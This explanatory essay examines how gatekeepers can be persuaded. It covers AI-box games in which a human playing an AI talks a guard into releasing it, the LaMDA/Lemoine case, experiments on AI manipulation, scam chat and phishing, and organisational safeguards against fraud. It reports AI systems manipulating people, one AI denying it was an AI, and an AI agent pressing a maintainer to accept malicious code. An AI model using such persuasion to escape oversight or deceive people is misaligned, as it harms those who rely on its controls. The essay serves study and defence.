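Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, devised the game in 2002 to settle an argument. Some people thought they could make a dangerous AI safe by keeping it in a "box", sealed hardware that let it exchange text with its programmers and do nothing else. Yudkowsky replied that an AI much cleverer than a human would persuade someone to let it out. His opponents said they could always just say no, and couldn't imagine anything an AI could say to change their minds. In a mailing-list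 post that year, Yudkowsky said he meant the game to show them they were wrong.

### The rules

One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They type to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays him a small sum ($10 in the first game and $20 in the second). In those two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards and says he had already followed the ones for the AI player.

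The AI player may lie to the gatekeeper, manipulate him and invent facts about the imaginary world, such as the results of a safety test. The gatekeeper may argue, ignore good arguments or step out of character, but he may not stop talking or consult friends. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed.

The gatekeeper also has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does a gift that a real AI could use to escape. One AI player lost even though, in the story, the gatekeeper had given the AI access to hospital databases and let it release tiny robots into the atmosphere.

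Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained in 2002 that he didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they wouldn't have been convinced.

### The known results

Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!*, a later essay, reports that he won both of the first games. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing the AI. He thought they were curious rather than really convinced that they would refuse, but he played three more games after checking that the players could afford to lose. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has said almost nothing about his method except that he used no bribe or clever trick.

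Others have described their games in more detail, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Tuxedage, a member who had already lost once as the AI, tried again in 2013 and beat SoundLogic, who had won all his earlier games as gatekeeper. Tuxedage had studied SoundLogic's personality and moral views and prepared 30 to 40 lines of attack, expecting to have time for seven or eight. SoundLogic had first given Tuxedage a 1% chance of winning, then raised it to 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's previous games.

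In the comments on Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, SoundLogic said that after some thought he no longer stood by his decision to let the AI out. He described it as a phase that Tuxedage had induced in him and that had lasted too long to call a momentary lapse. With a real AI, he would have changed his mind too late.

Tuxedage then lost two games to gatekeepers who paid $300 to play and had agreed to pay $750 if he won. Both gatekeepers said they had come close to releasing him. Tuxedage wondered whether he had won earlier through skill or luck, and whether his opponents praised his play partly because they had paid for it.

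In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability, but released Ra after about four hours. They played without a stake because Datawitch, a well-paid software engineer, wouldn't have cared about $20.

*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) is the most informative account because it includes a log of the game. The gatekeeper, a friend called Tarwedge, had put his chance of losing at 0%. For two hours he asked most of the questions and left pinkgothic little time to argue. But pinkgothic kept returning to an appeal to sympathy, and Tarwedge eventually ran out of answers. He released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the time limit, and would have won if he had checked the time.

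The players had to reconstruct part of the log from memory. A colleague who reviewed the game accepted the result, but thought the AI might have been helped by a backstory in which competent people had built it. Even pinkgothic attributed the win more to chance than to skill.

*Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes a failed attempt by its author, Double, to persuade a gatekeeper to release the AI. Double threatened to make the conversation so unpleasant that the gatekeeper would give in to end it. The threat was a bluff, the gatekeeper was unmoved, and Double gave up. Such a threat would have worked on Double, who had assumed it would work on everyone. The tactic also depended on the rule that the gatekeeper must keep reading, whereas a real guard could walk away.

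### A game without rewards

The AI player can offer the gatekeeper unlimited riches within the story but nothing in real life. Yudkowsky barred real rewards and threats because he wanted to test persuasion through text alone.

The game therefore lacks the hope of payment that an advance-fee scam relies on. The gatekeeper knows that he will never receive anything he is promised, so in the test for a bribe, *qR* > *k* + *m*, the chance of payment *q* is zero however large the promise. AI players have to use other methods, and they report using sympathy, moral argument, time pressure and surprise.

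A real AI might be able to make believable promises. A guard with a sick child might listen to an AI that had already solved hard medical problems. In this respect, the game makes the AI player's job harder than a real AI's would be.

In another respect the game makes the job too easy, because the gatekeeper's expected loss *k* and the price of his conscience *m* are also close to zero. A gatekeeper who gives in loses $10 and harms nobody. With so little at stake, curiosity, politeness or the wish for an interesting result could decide the outcome. Even the $40 that SoundLogic lost went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work, and the players may have been happy to donate to it.

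Yudkowsky won both games played for small stakes but only one of the three played for large stakes. This suggests that money helps gatekeepers resist, but five games are too few to settle the question. If money made no difference and he won three of the five, there would still be a 30% chance that both small-stakes games were among his wins. The gatekeeper who lost a large-stakes game later said that he had meant to be indifferent to the stakes and had wanted to see the methods.

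### What the wins show

If even one win is genuine, at least one person could be persuaded to release the AI. Yudkowsky's opponents claimed only that they themselves could not be. Someone else's defeat doesn't disprove that, but it undermines their main reason for believing it. Yudkowsky points out that someone who can't think of an argument that would convince them may just not have found it yet.

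The gatekeepers' predictions support him. Tarwedge and Datawitch were sure they would win, and both lost. Milgram's volunteers and Hofling's nurses also complied far more often than people had predicted. But the two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage for higher stakes were confident too, and had put his chances at 2% and less than 1%. Tuxedage also badly misjudged his chances, which he had put at 90% and 85%.

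The wins can't tell us how often people would give in. The table lists the games described above, along with three more of Tuxedage's.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper's stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three later opponents | Thousands of dollars | One released, two refused |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Released |
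| Tuxedage | Alexei and one anonymous player | $750 each | Both refused |
| Tuxedage | Two others | Not stated | One released, one refused |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | Refused |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None mentioned | Released |
| Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |
| Double | DaemonicSigil | None | Refused |

The gatekeeper released the AI in seven of these 14 games. With so few games, the true release rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 77% even if they were a random sample, and they are far from one. Players are more likely to write up a surprising defeat than a game in which the gatekeeper refused for two hours, and one reader of Datawitch's account admitted to winning as gatekeeper without reporting it. The table also leaves out SoundLogic's earlier victories. Tuxedage said that AI wins were rare exceptions among many games.

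The players also chose to take part, and most came from a small community that takes arguments about AI unusually seriously. Some gatekeepers paid to find out what could persuade them. A bank clerk or prison guard might be harder to interest in the AI's arguments, or easier to wear down.

### The missing transcripts

Without a transcript, nobody outside the game can tell why a gatekeeper gave in. Some sceptics suspect that Yudkowsky's opponents agreed to lose because a win for the AI would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. Releasing the AI for a real-world reason like this would go against the spirit of the rules, but only the players would know. Tuxedage partly answered this worry by letting an earlier opponent read the log of his game against SoundLogic and confirm that he had followed the rules.

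The log pinkgothic published shows that Yudkowsky had a good reason for secrecy. One reader immediately said he would never have done what Tarwedge did if he were worried about the AI. But he also found the log very convincing evidence that somebody would, so publishing it may have helped Yudkowsky's case more than hiding it would have.

Secrecy also keeps future gatekeepers from learning how to resist. The anonymous player who beat Tuxedage said he might well have lost if he hadn't read Tuxedage's accounts of earlier games, which helped him recognise a tactic just in time. But there is a reasonable case for privacy. Datawitch told Ra things too personal to publish, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy.

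A bet could provide evidence without a transcript. One of Datawitch's readers offered to play gatekeeper and stake at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. At those stakes, an AI player would profit on average with a chance of winning above about 9%, and one who could win half the time would expect to make $4,500. The reader predicted that nobody would accept. A refusal would be weak evidence, however, because both Yudkowsky and Tuxedage found losing so miserable that they wanted to stop playing.

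### A better persuader and a more careful guard

Yudkowsky's argument was about an AI far more capable than any human, but the AI players were ordinary people. If they could sometimes win in a few hours, such an AI should do better. It might also have much more time. Datawitch imagines having to talk to one for eight hours a day as a job. If a guard had a 1% chance of giving in each day, independent of the other days, the chance that he gave in at least once over 250 working days would be about 92%.

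But a real guard would have far more to lose than $10, and might believe that releasing the AI could kill people. He might also have colleagues to consult, as did the nurses who mostly refused to give an overdose. A player guarding the AI in the game can't consult colleagues or take a real night to think. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI player must convince a committee, but said he didn't have time to run it.

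Another of Datawitch's readers compared the game to a prison, where inmates talk to guards every day and almost never persuade one to let them out. Guards have strong reasons to refuse, but no inmate is as persuasive as the AI Yudkowsky had in mind. The comparison gives reason to doubt that an ordinary person would often succeed outside the game, but it doesn't show how a guard would respond to a much better persuader.

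An AI might not need to persuade anyone, because companies don't usually keep their systems in boxes. As Datawitch points out, Google and OpenAI gave theirs internet access within months of launching them. Human gatekeepers still matter when a company's staff must judge whether a new system is safe to release, partly by reading what it writes.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2021, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, for hateful or discriminatory language. After months of talking to it, he came to believe that it was sentient, with experiences and feelings of its own. He put his case to Google's executives in 2022, and they rejected it. He also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to congressional staff about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. In June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality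 rules, and he published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google dismissed him the next month.

As in the game, the system could affect Lemoine only through text, and he came to sympathise with it. Unlike the players, he was doing his real job, and he lost it. His case is therefore evidence that a conversation with an AI can lead someone to act on its behalf and seriously harm his own interests, which a game with $10 at stake can't show.

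In other ways, Lemoine's case is weaker evidence than the game. He had not resolved beforehand to refuse LaMDA anything, and he had no power to release it. There is also no good evidence that LaMDA was trying to persuade him. When the Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine told her that she had treated it like a robot, so it had given her the answer she seemed to want. LaMDA could have done the same with the answers that moved him, in which case he may have done much of the persuading himself.

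Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Lemoine's. LaMDA was much weaker than today's models, so a rate of one in several hundred is weak evidence of how people would respond to a more persuasive system trying to get out. Google lost control of some confidential information but not of LaMDA, because Lemoine, who took its side, had no way to release it.

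## How persuasive AI systems have proved in experiments

A handful of AI-box games and one engineer's conversations with LaMDA can't show how AI systems compare with people as persuaders. Researchers have since paid thousands of participants to talk to both. Some studies measured whether participants changed their opinions, and others whether they would make a small sacrifice, such as giving away part of a bonus. The most important question about a gatekeeper is whether she can be persuaded to do something harmful that her duty forbids. Researchers have hardly tested this, because an experiment that caused real harm would be unethical.

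### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the main comparison of AI and human persuaders. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the researchers published their plans for each experiment beforehand. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

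All the human persuaders except the random members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000. The tournament winners had beaten more than 1,000 other people over three weeks, and the debaters included four world champions.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | £12 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
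| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30 | About 16 paid hours in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinion by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. No individual human did better than the AI average after the researchers adjusted for chance.

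The researchers built a tool that showed the coached debaters what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but they gained only about one point in persuasiveness, which could have been chance.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

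### Speed and volume

The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Speed and length therefore seem to explain most of the gap, but the researchers changed both together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

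The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the result from the slowed-down AI, because the 13 groups differed in many other ways.

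Some of the humans' slowness came from the rules of the experiment, which didn't let them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Salespeople and fraudsters who work from scripts don't have these limits.

### Donations and petitions

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

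That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain. It came mostly from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

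In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, several of the same researchers (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested another small act by having AI systems ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

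Giving people many facts about the issue was among the most effective of eight strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, where it added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. The researchers also compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, and found no correlation between how much each one changed opinions and how many signatures it got. With only 15 combinations, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

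The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but it won extra signatures mainly from those who did. Getting people to act may therefore depend less on changing their minds than on finding those already inclined to agree.

### When the target is paid to resist

Participants in the donation experiment had little reason to resist persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a reason by paying them for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, argued for an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

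Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the rates were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. These rates overstate the effect of persuasion, because people also make mistakes unaided. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55.1% when Claude did. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the humans did.

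Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans' influence stayed the same. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people were learning to distrust it. After a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such gap with human persuaders, as there should have been if the cause were simply that some quiz takers were more stubborn or knowledgeable.

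The AI's advantage was less consistent with another model, DeepSeek v3, which beat the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the humans from their earlier experiment.

The two research teams also disagree about why AI persuades. In the quiz, part of Claude's advantage seemed to come from words that express certainty, such as "completely". In the policy conversations, however, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive.

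### Telling an AI to manipulate

A persuader can also use tactics that bypass a person's judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied these tactics in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

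In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% when it did not. Yet the instructions usually made no significant difference to what people believed or did. With or without them, the model influenced people more than the cards did on most measures in policy and finance. Results for supplements were mixed, and on one measure the model without the instructions did worse than the cards.

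The AI succeeded less often when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. It may have resorted to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that those appeals backfire. The experiments also had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether a person would have done better, and participants could lose no more than a small bonus.

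### A week with a friendly stranger

Fraudsters often have weeks to win someone's trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance baiting, or pig butchering, the type of fraud that destroyed Heartland Tri-State Bank. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and won their trust by text, and senior colleagues then took over to extract the money. In Herley's model, most of those workers' time is part of *C*, the cost of pursuing people, and conversation software could do much of their work.

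In one experiment, researchers asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, supposedly for a study of online relationships. One partner was a human and the other was an AI pretending to be human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the humans with 18%. Volunteers also said they trusted the AI more, and they sent it most of their messages.

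The experiment was completed by 22 people, so the percentages mean that about ten installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. If all four also installed the AI's app, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If at least one of them did not, the figure would be about 7% or higher. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may have wanted the productivity tool more. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scam workers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail.

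The experiment suggests that an AI has advantages beyond speed and volume. This AI wrote short messages, added typing mistakes and waited minutes before replying, but volunteers still preferred it. They described it as attentive and a good listener. One volunteer asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed its denial. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, so the week's conversations had contained clues.

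### Personal tailoring

An AI can easily look up its target before it writes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent 101 people either a control email or a phishing email based on information about them. The control email got clicks from 12% of recipients, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written by an AI working alone, and 56% for emails the AI wrote with human help. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the AI alone could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, so it may not have matched the experts.

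Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 7,700 people, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Their software needed only an email address to collect personal information about its owner. According to Phishing Tackle, a security company's blog, the personalised emails had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, fraudsters can send tailored messages to ordinary people as well as to finance directors.

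The evidence that tailoring an argument to someone's personality makes it more persuasive is weaker. Akbulut and colleagues cite one team that found messages matched to people's psychological profiles significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small benefits from personalisation. This may be because details about a person's job make a false sender look real, which a well-chosen argument can't do. But Francia and colleagues found that a wrong detail has the opposite effect.

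### Who is easier to persuade

The AI's lead over humans in the policy conversations was fairly uniform. It was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 groups the researchers examined, defined by features such as age, politics and personality. The lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

People may still differ in how easily they are persuaded. In the quiz, some followed Claude on one of the ten questions and others on all ten, though chance and general knowledge would produce some of that range.

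In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after every message from an AI instead of only at the start and end. They sorted 84 people into a group of 44, whose beliefs hardly changed, and a group of 40, whose beliefs shifted more than ten times as much on average. The second group's beliefs shifted mostly in the first few messages, then drifted part of the way back.

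The split into two groups may be artificial, because the sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, even when people differ only by degree. The early shift is more interesting, because a gatekeeper who waits before acting may partly return to her original view.

Moore and colleagues also found that messages appealing to authority were associated with smaller changes in belief, both in 32 of their own conversations and in a larger set of earlier debates. *When LLMs Manipulate*, by Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), reports the opposite from 120 volunteers, but relies on a vulnerability index that the researchers devised themselves. In both studies the AI cited experts or institutions to support a claim, which is very different from a caller claiming to be the gatekeeper's boss.

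In the DeepMind experiments, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

### From donors to gatekeepers

An AI that raises more money for charity than a human canvasser may still be unable to persuade an honest employee to do something she knows is wrong. Someone who donates part of a bonus is giving away her own money with no risk of punishment, and her conscience probably favours giving. A gatekeeper who takes a bribe risks punishment for something her conscience opposes.

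The donation result is more relevant to a gatekeeper who has been deceived, because she also thinks she is doing something good or at least proper. A help desk agent who resets a password for a supposed colleague wants to help, much as the people who signed the petitions already supported the cause. If she judges the caller only by what he tells her, the plausible details an AI supplies should persuade her too, whether or not they are true.

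AI persuasion should work less well on someone who can check the story elsewhere. Liu and colleagues forbade their quiz takers to search the web, but a payments clerk can telephone the real chief executive, whose answer doesn't depend on what the AI has claimed in a chat.

The participants were also paid to keep reading. Most people can ignore a stranger's messages, as most of the older adults did with the fake government agency. Help desk agents and software maintainers can't do this as easily, because answering strangers is part of their work. But many attacks on them come by telephone, and these experiments were almost entirely in text. Moore and colleagues found that an AI could also persuade people by voice, but that test had only 24 participants and no human persuaders for comparison.

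The effects faded over several months, which is reassuring about elections because a voter has to stay persuaded until polling day. But this gives a gatekeeper little protection, since a bank transfer takes minutes, and one AI-box player released the AI and regretted it only after the game was over.

The size of the effects in these experiments can't be applied directly to gatekeepers. An AI that raises the share of people who sign a petition by 20 percentage points won't necessarily raise a clerk's chance of wiring money to a criminal from 1% to 21%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI raises signing from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds of signing by about 2.3. The same change in odds would raise the clerk's chance of complying from 1% to about 2.3%. She would still almost always refuse, but an attacker who approached 50 such clerks would have a 69% chance of at least one success,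 up from 39%. Nobody knows whether the odds would change by the same factor, because a duty to refuse may make persuasion less effective, or an unusual request may make people more alert.

The closest real evidence is the incident in which an AI agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and he refused. One refusal is very little evidence of how often others would give in. Akbulut and colleagues consider causing real harm in an experiment indefensible, but researchers can test a harmful request without causing any. Hofling's caller ordered twice the maximum dose on the label, but the capsules were harmless. With an employer's permission, researchers could have AI systems and human callers ask a help desk to reset passwords for dummy accounts, and count how often each succeeds.

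## How to build a safety barrier that includes people

Training and careful hiring can't make a gatekeeper immune to persuasion, but an organisation can arrange its safeguards so that one person's mistake isn't enough to cause harm. The psychologist James Reason (2000) compared such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each barrier, such as a rule, an alarm or a second signature, has holes, and harm gets through only when the holes in all of them line up.

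Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people on the spot, such as a clerk skipping a call-back. Others are latent conditions, which are weaknesses that managers and designers created earlier, such as understaffing. A latent condition can go unnoticed for years until it combines with someone's mistake.

Extra barriers help much only if their holes are in different places. One cause can open holes in several barriers at once, although *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's picture as opening and closing at random, so that they line up only by chance. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, gives the example of a hurried technician who mislabels an X-ray and a hurried surgeon who doesn't notice. If staff also rush the step of marking where to operate, hurry has weakened three barriers that look separate.

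### Two approvers

Suppose two people must approve every payment, and each wrongly approves 5% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, a bad request gets past both of them 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

Engineers who rely on duplicate equipment, such as backup pumps, often use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from something that disables all of them together. For two approvers who each fail with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly

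β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If a fifth of each approver's failures come from a shared cause, such as a domineering boss or a forged document that both of them trust, this gives

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 1.16%

That is about one bad request in 86, more than four times the independent figure. The table shows what happens if the organisation then tries to improve.

| Arrangement | Chance that a bad request gets through |
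|---|---|
| One approver | 5% |
| Two approvers, independent | 0.25% |
| Two approvers, a fifth of failures shared | 1.16% |
| Three approvers, a fifth of failures shared | 1.01% |
| Two approvers, a fifth shared, each missing only 2.5% | 0.54% |
| Two approvers, a twentieth of failures shared | 0.48% |

Adding a third approver hardly helps, because 1% of bad requests get through from the shared cause alone, however many people sign. Making the two approvers less alike helps more than halving each one's error rate. At Heartland, where the approvers all worked for Hanes, β was probably close to 1.

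Adding a second approver can also make both less careful, since each may assume the other has checked. But with β at 0.2, the pair would do worse than a single approver who missed 5% of bad requests only if each of them missed more than 16%. So dual control is usually worth having, though it may provide much less protection than it seems.

### Attackers look for the holes

Accidents happen at random, but an attacker can choose the target, the moment and the number of attempts. He can look for the most susceptible employee, who may be far easier to persuade than the average one.

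An attacker's choice of moment can matter even more. Suppose both approvers are rushed during the same hour in every ten. Each misses 32% of bad requests in that hour and 2% the rest of the time, which still averages 5%. A bad request that arrives at a random time has about a 1.06% chance of getting past both, close to the beta-factor result. One that arrives in the rushed hour has a 10.2% chance. An organisation that relied on the pair's average miss rate would underestimate the chances of an attacker who chose that hour by a factor of nearly ten.

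He can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1.16% chance of success, he has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts, compared with 14% if the chance per attempt is 0.25%. He can create a shared cause himself, too, as the impostors in the New York fraud did with their false lawyers.

### Checking through a separate channel

A gatekeeper who receives an unusual request can confirm it through contact details she already has. Which?, a British consumer organisation, gives this advice to the public. It works because an impostor who can control an email account or imitate a voice seldom controls the telephone number in the company's own directory. The gatekeeper has to place the call herself, and not to a number given in the message, since that would reach the impostor.

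British fraud figures are consistent with checks of this kind working. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, reports that losses from fake chief executives, false invoices and other impersonation fell to record lows in 2025, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. Confirming someone's identity exposes an impostor, but a man sending money to a supposed girlfriend will confirm that he means to pay her. However, UK Finance credits the fall to the industry's spending on prevention and customer education in general, so the figures can't show how much call-backs contributed. Criminals may also have moved to romance and investment scams because those scams pay better.

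The time spent on checks depends on how many payments need a call. If a clerk makes 5,000 payments a year, a five-minute call for each would take 417 hours. Calling only when the recipient's account is new or has changed would take about 21 hours, if that applies to 5% of payments. A narrow rule is also easier to follow, because a clerk who has to make thousands of pointless calls will start to skip them.

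A separate channel does not protect against a bribed employee. It is also weak when the harmful request really comes from a superior. If staff had phoned Hanes to confirm his wires, he would have said they were genuine.

### Enforced delay

Urgency works by getting the gatekeeper to act before she has time to think or ask anyone. A compulsory wait removes that advantage, as long as neither she nor the person making the request can shorten it. Some of the persuasion may also wear off during the wait, as it did within a single conversation in Moore and colleagues' experiment.

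Since October 2024, British payment rules have allowed a bank to hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the customer orders it, if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Previously, it had to pay or refuse by the end of the next business day. The bank can use the extra time to contact the customer or the police, and must cover any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay.

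Annual totals can't show whether this power works. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. That was the new rule's first full year, but the rise might have been larger without it. In the month the rule took effect, Britain also began requiring banks to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making payments, and banks reimbursed 88% of the losses covered in the first year. This gave banks another new reason to stop suspicious transfers, while an outsourced help desk that doesn't pay for break-ins has the opposite incentive.

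Better figures exist for the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains bank branch and post office staff to recognise customers who may be fraud victims and call the police. According to UK Finance, it led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests in 2025 and prevented the theft of £58.8 million. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* gives £54.7 million for 2023.

The 2025 figures work out at about £4,900 prevented per call and one arrest for every 88 calls, so the scheme does much more to interrupt payments than to catch criminals. The sum prevented is less certain than the number of calls, because some customers might have changed their minds without help and others may have gone home and paid online. The scheme also protects only people who come to a counter, and the £58.8 million is small beside the £1.28 billion that criminals stole.

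Delay inconveniences honest customers, and it can seriously harm someone who needs to complete a house purchase that day. It also does little against a patient attacker. A four-day wait would not have stopped the person behind Jia Tan, who spent more than two years gaining control of XZ Utils.

### Limits that staff cannot override

A limit built into a system leaves an attacker with nobody to persuade. If a payments clerk's software blocks transfers over $10,000, an attacker can't get her to send more by flattering or frightening her.

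Limits also make losses more predictable if someone regularly reviews the payments, but without review they only slow a thief down. The most he can take is roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. With a limit of $1 million a day and an independent review every five working days, he could take about $5 million. The organisation could halve that by halving the limit or reviewing payments twice as often.

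The evidence for limits comes mostly from individual cases. The Singapore healthcare firm's signature rule stopped a fraudulent payment, but Heartland's staff exceeded a limit that was supposed to be part of the bank's wire system. Because a stated limit may not be enforced, an organisation can test it by asking an employee to try to break it.

Most limits need exceptions, and whoever grants them becomes the new gatekeeper. An attacker will then look for that person and invent an emergency, and the gatekeeper has to judge whether it is real. The limit still helps, because only two or three employees can approve a large payment instead of dozens, and those few can receive better training and more support.

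### Outside approvers and rotation

An approver who doesn't work for the person making the request can refuse without risking her job. In the beta-factor model, this lowers β by removing one of the most common shared causes of failure. Milgram's experiments support the idea indirectly, since participants found it much easier to defy the experimenter after two others had. But those two were sitting beside the participant, and a director who approves payments by email may not make it as easy for a nervous clerk to refuse.

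Outsiders usually know less about the business, so they may rely on the person requesting a payment to tell them the facts, as Heartland's directors did when Hanes explained away a large wire. An outside approver therefore needs her own source of information, such as a statement sent directly by another bank. She also takes longer, so she is better suited to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

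Rotation means moving people between jobs or changing who handles which request. It makes a long relationship with one gatekeeper less valuable to a fraudster or briber, who may have to start again with a stranger. It also exposes thefts that need constant attention to hide. For this reason, American bank regulators have long encouraged banks to make employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks away each year.

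Some experimental evidence supports rotation. In 2004, the economist Klaus Abbink repeated the bribery experiment he had published two years earlier with Irlenbusch and Renner, but participants now changed partners every round instead of keeping the same one throughout. Bribes were significantly smaller, and participants less often made a harmful decision in return for one. A briber who will never meet an official again has less reason to trust the official to keep the bargain.

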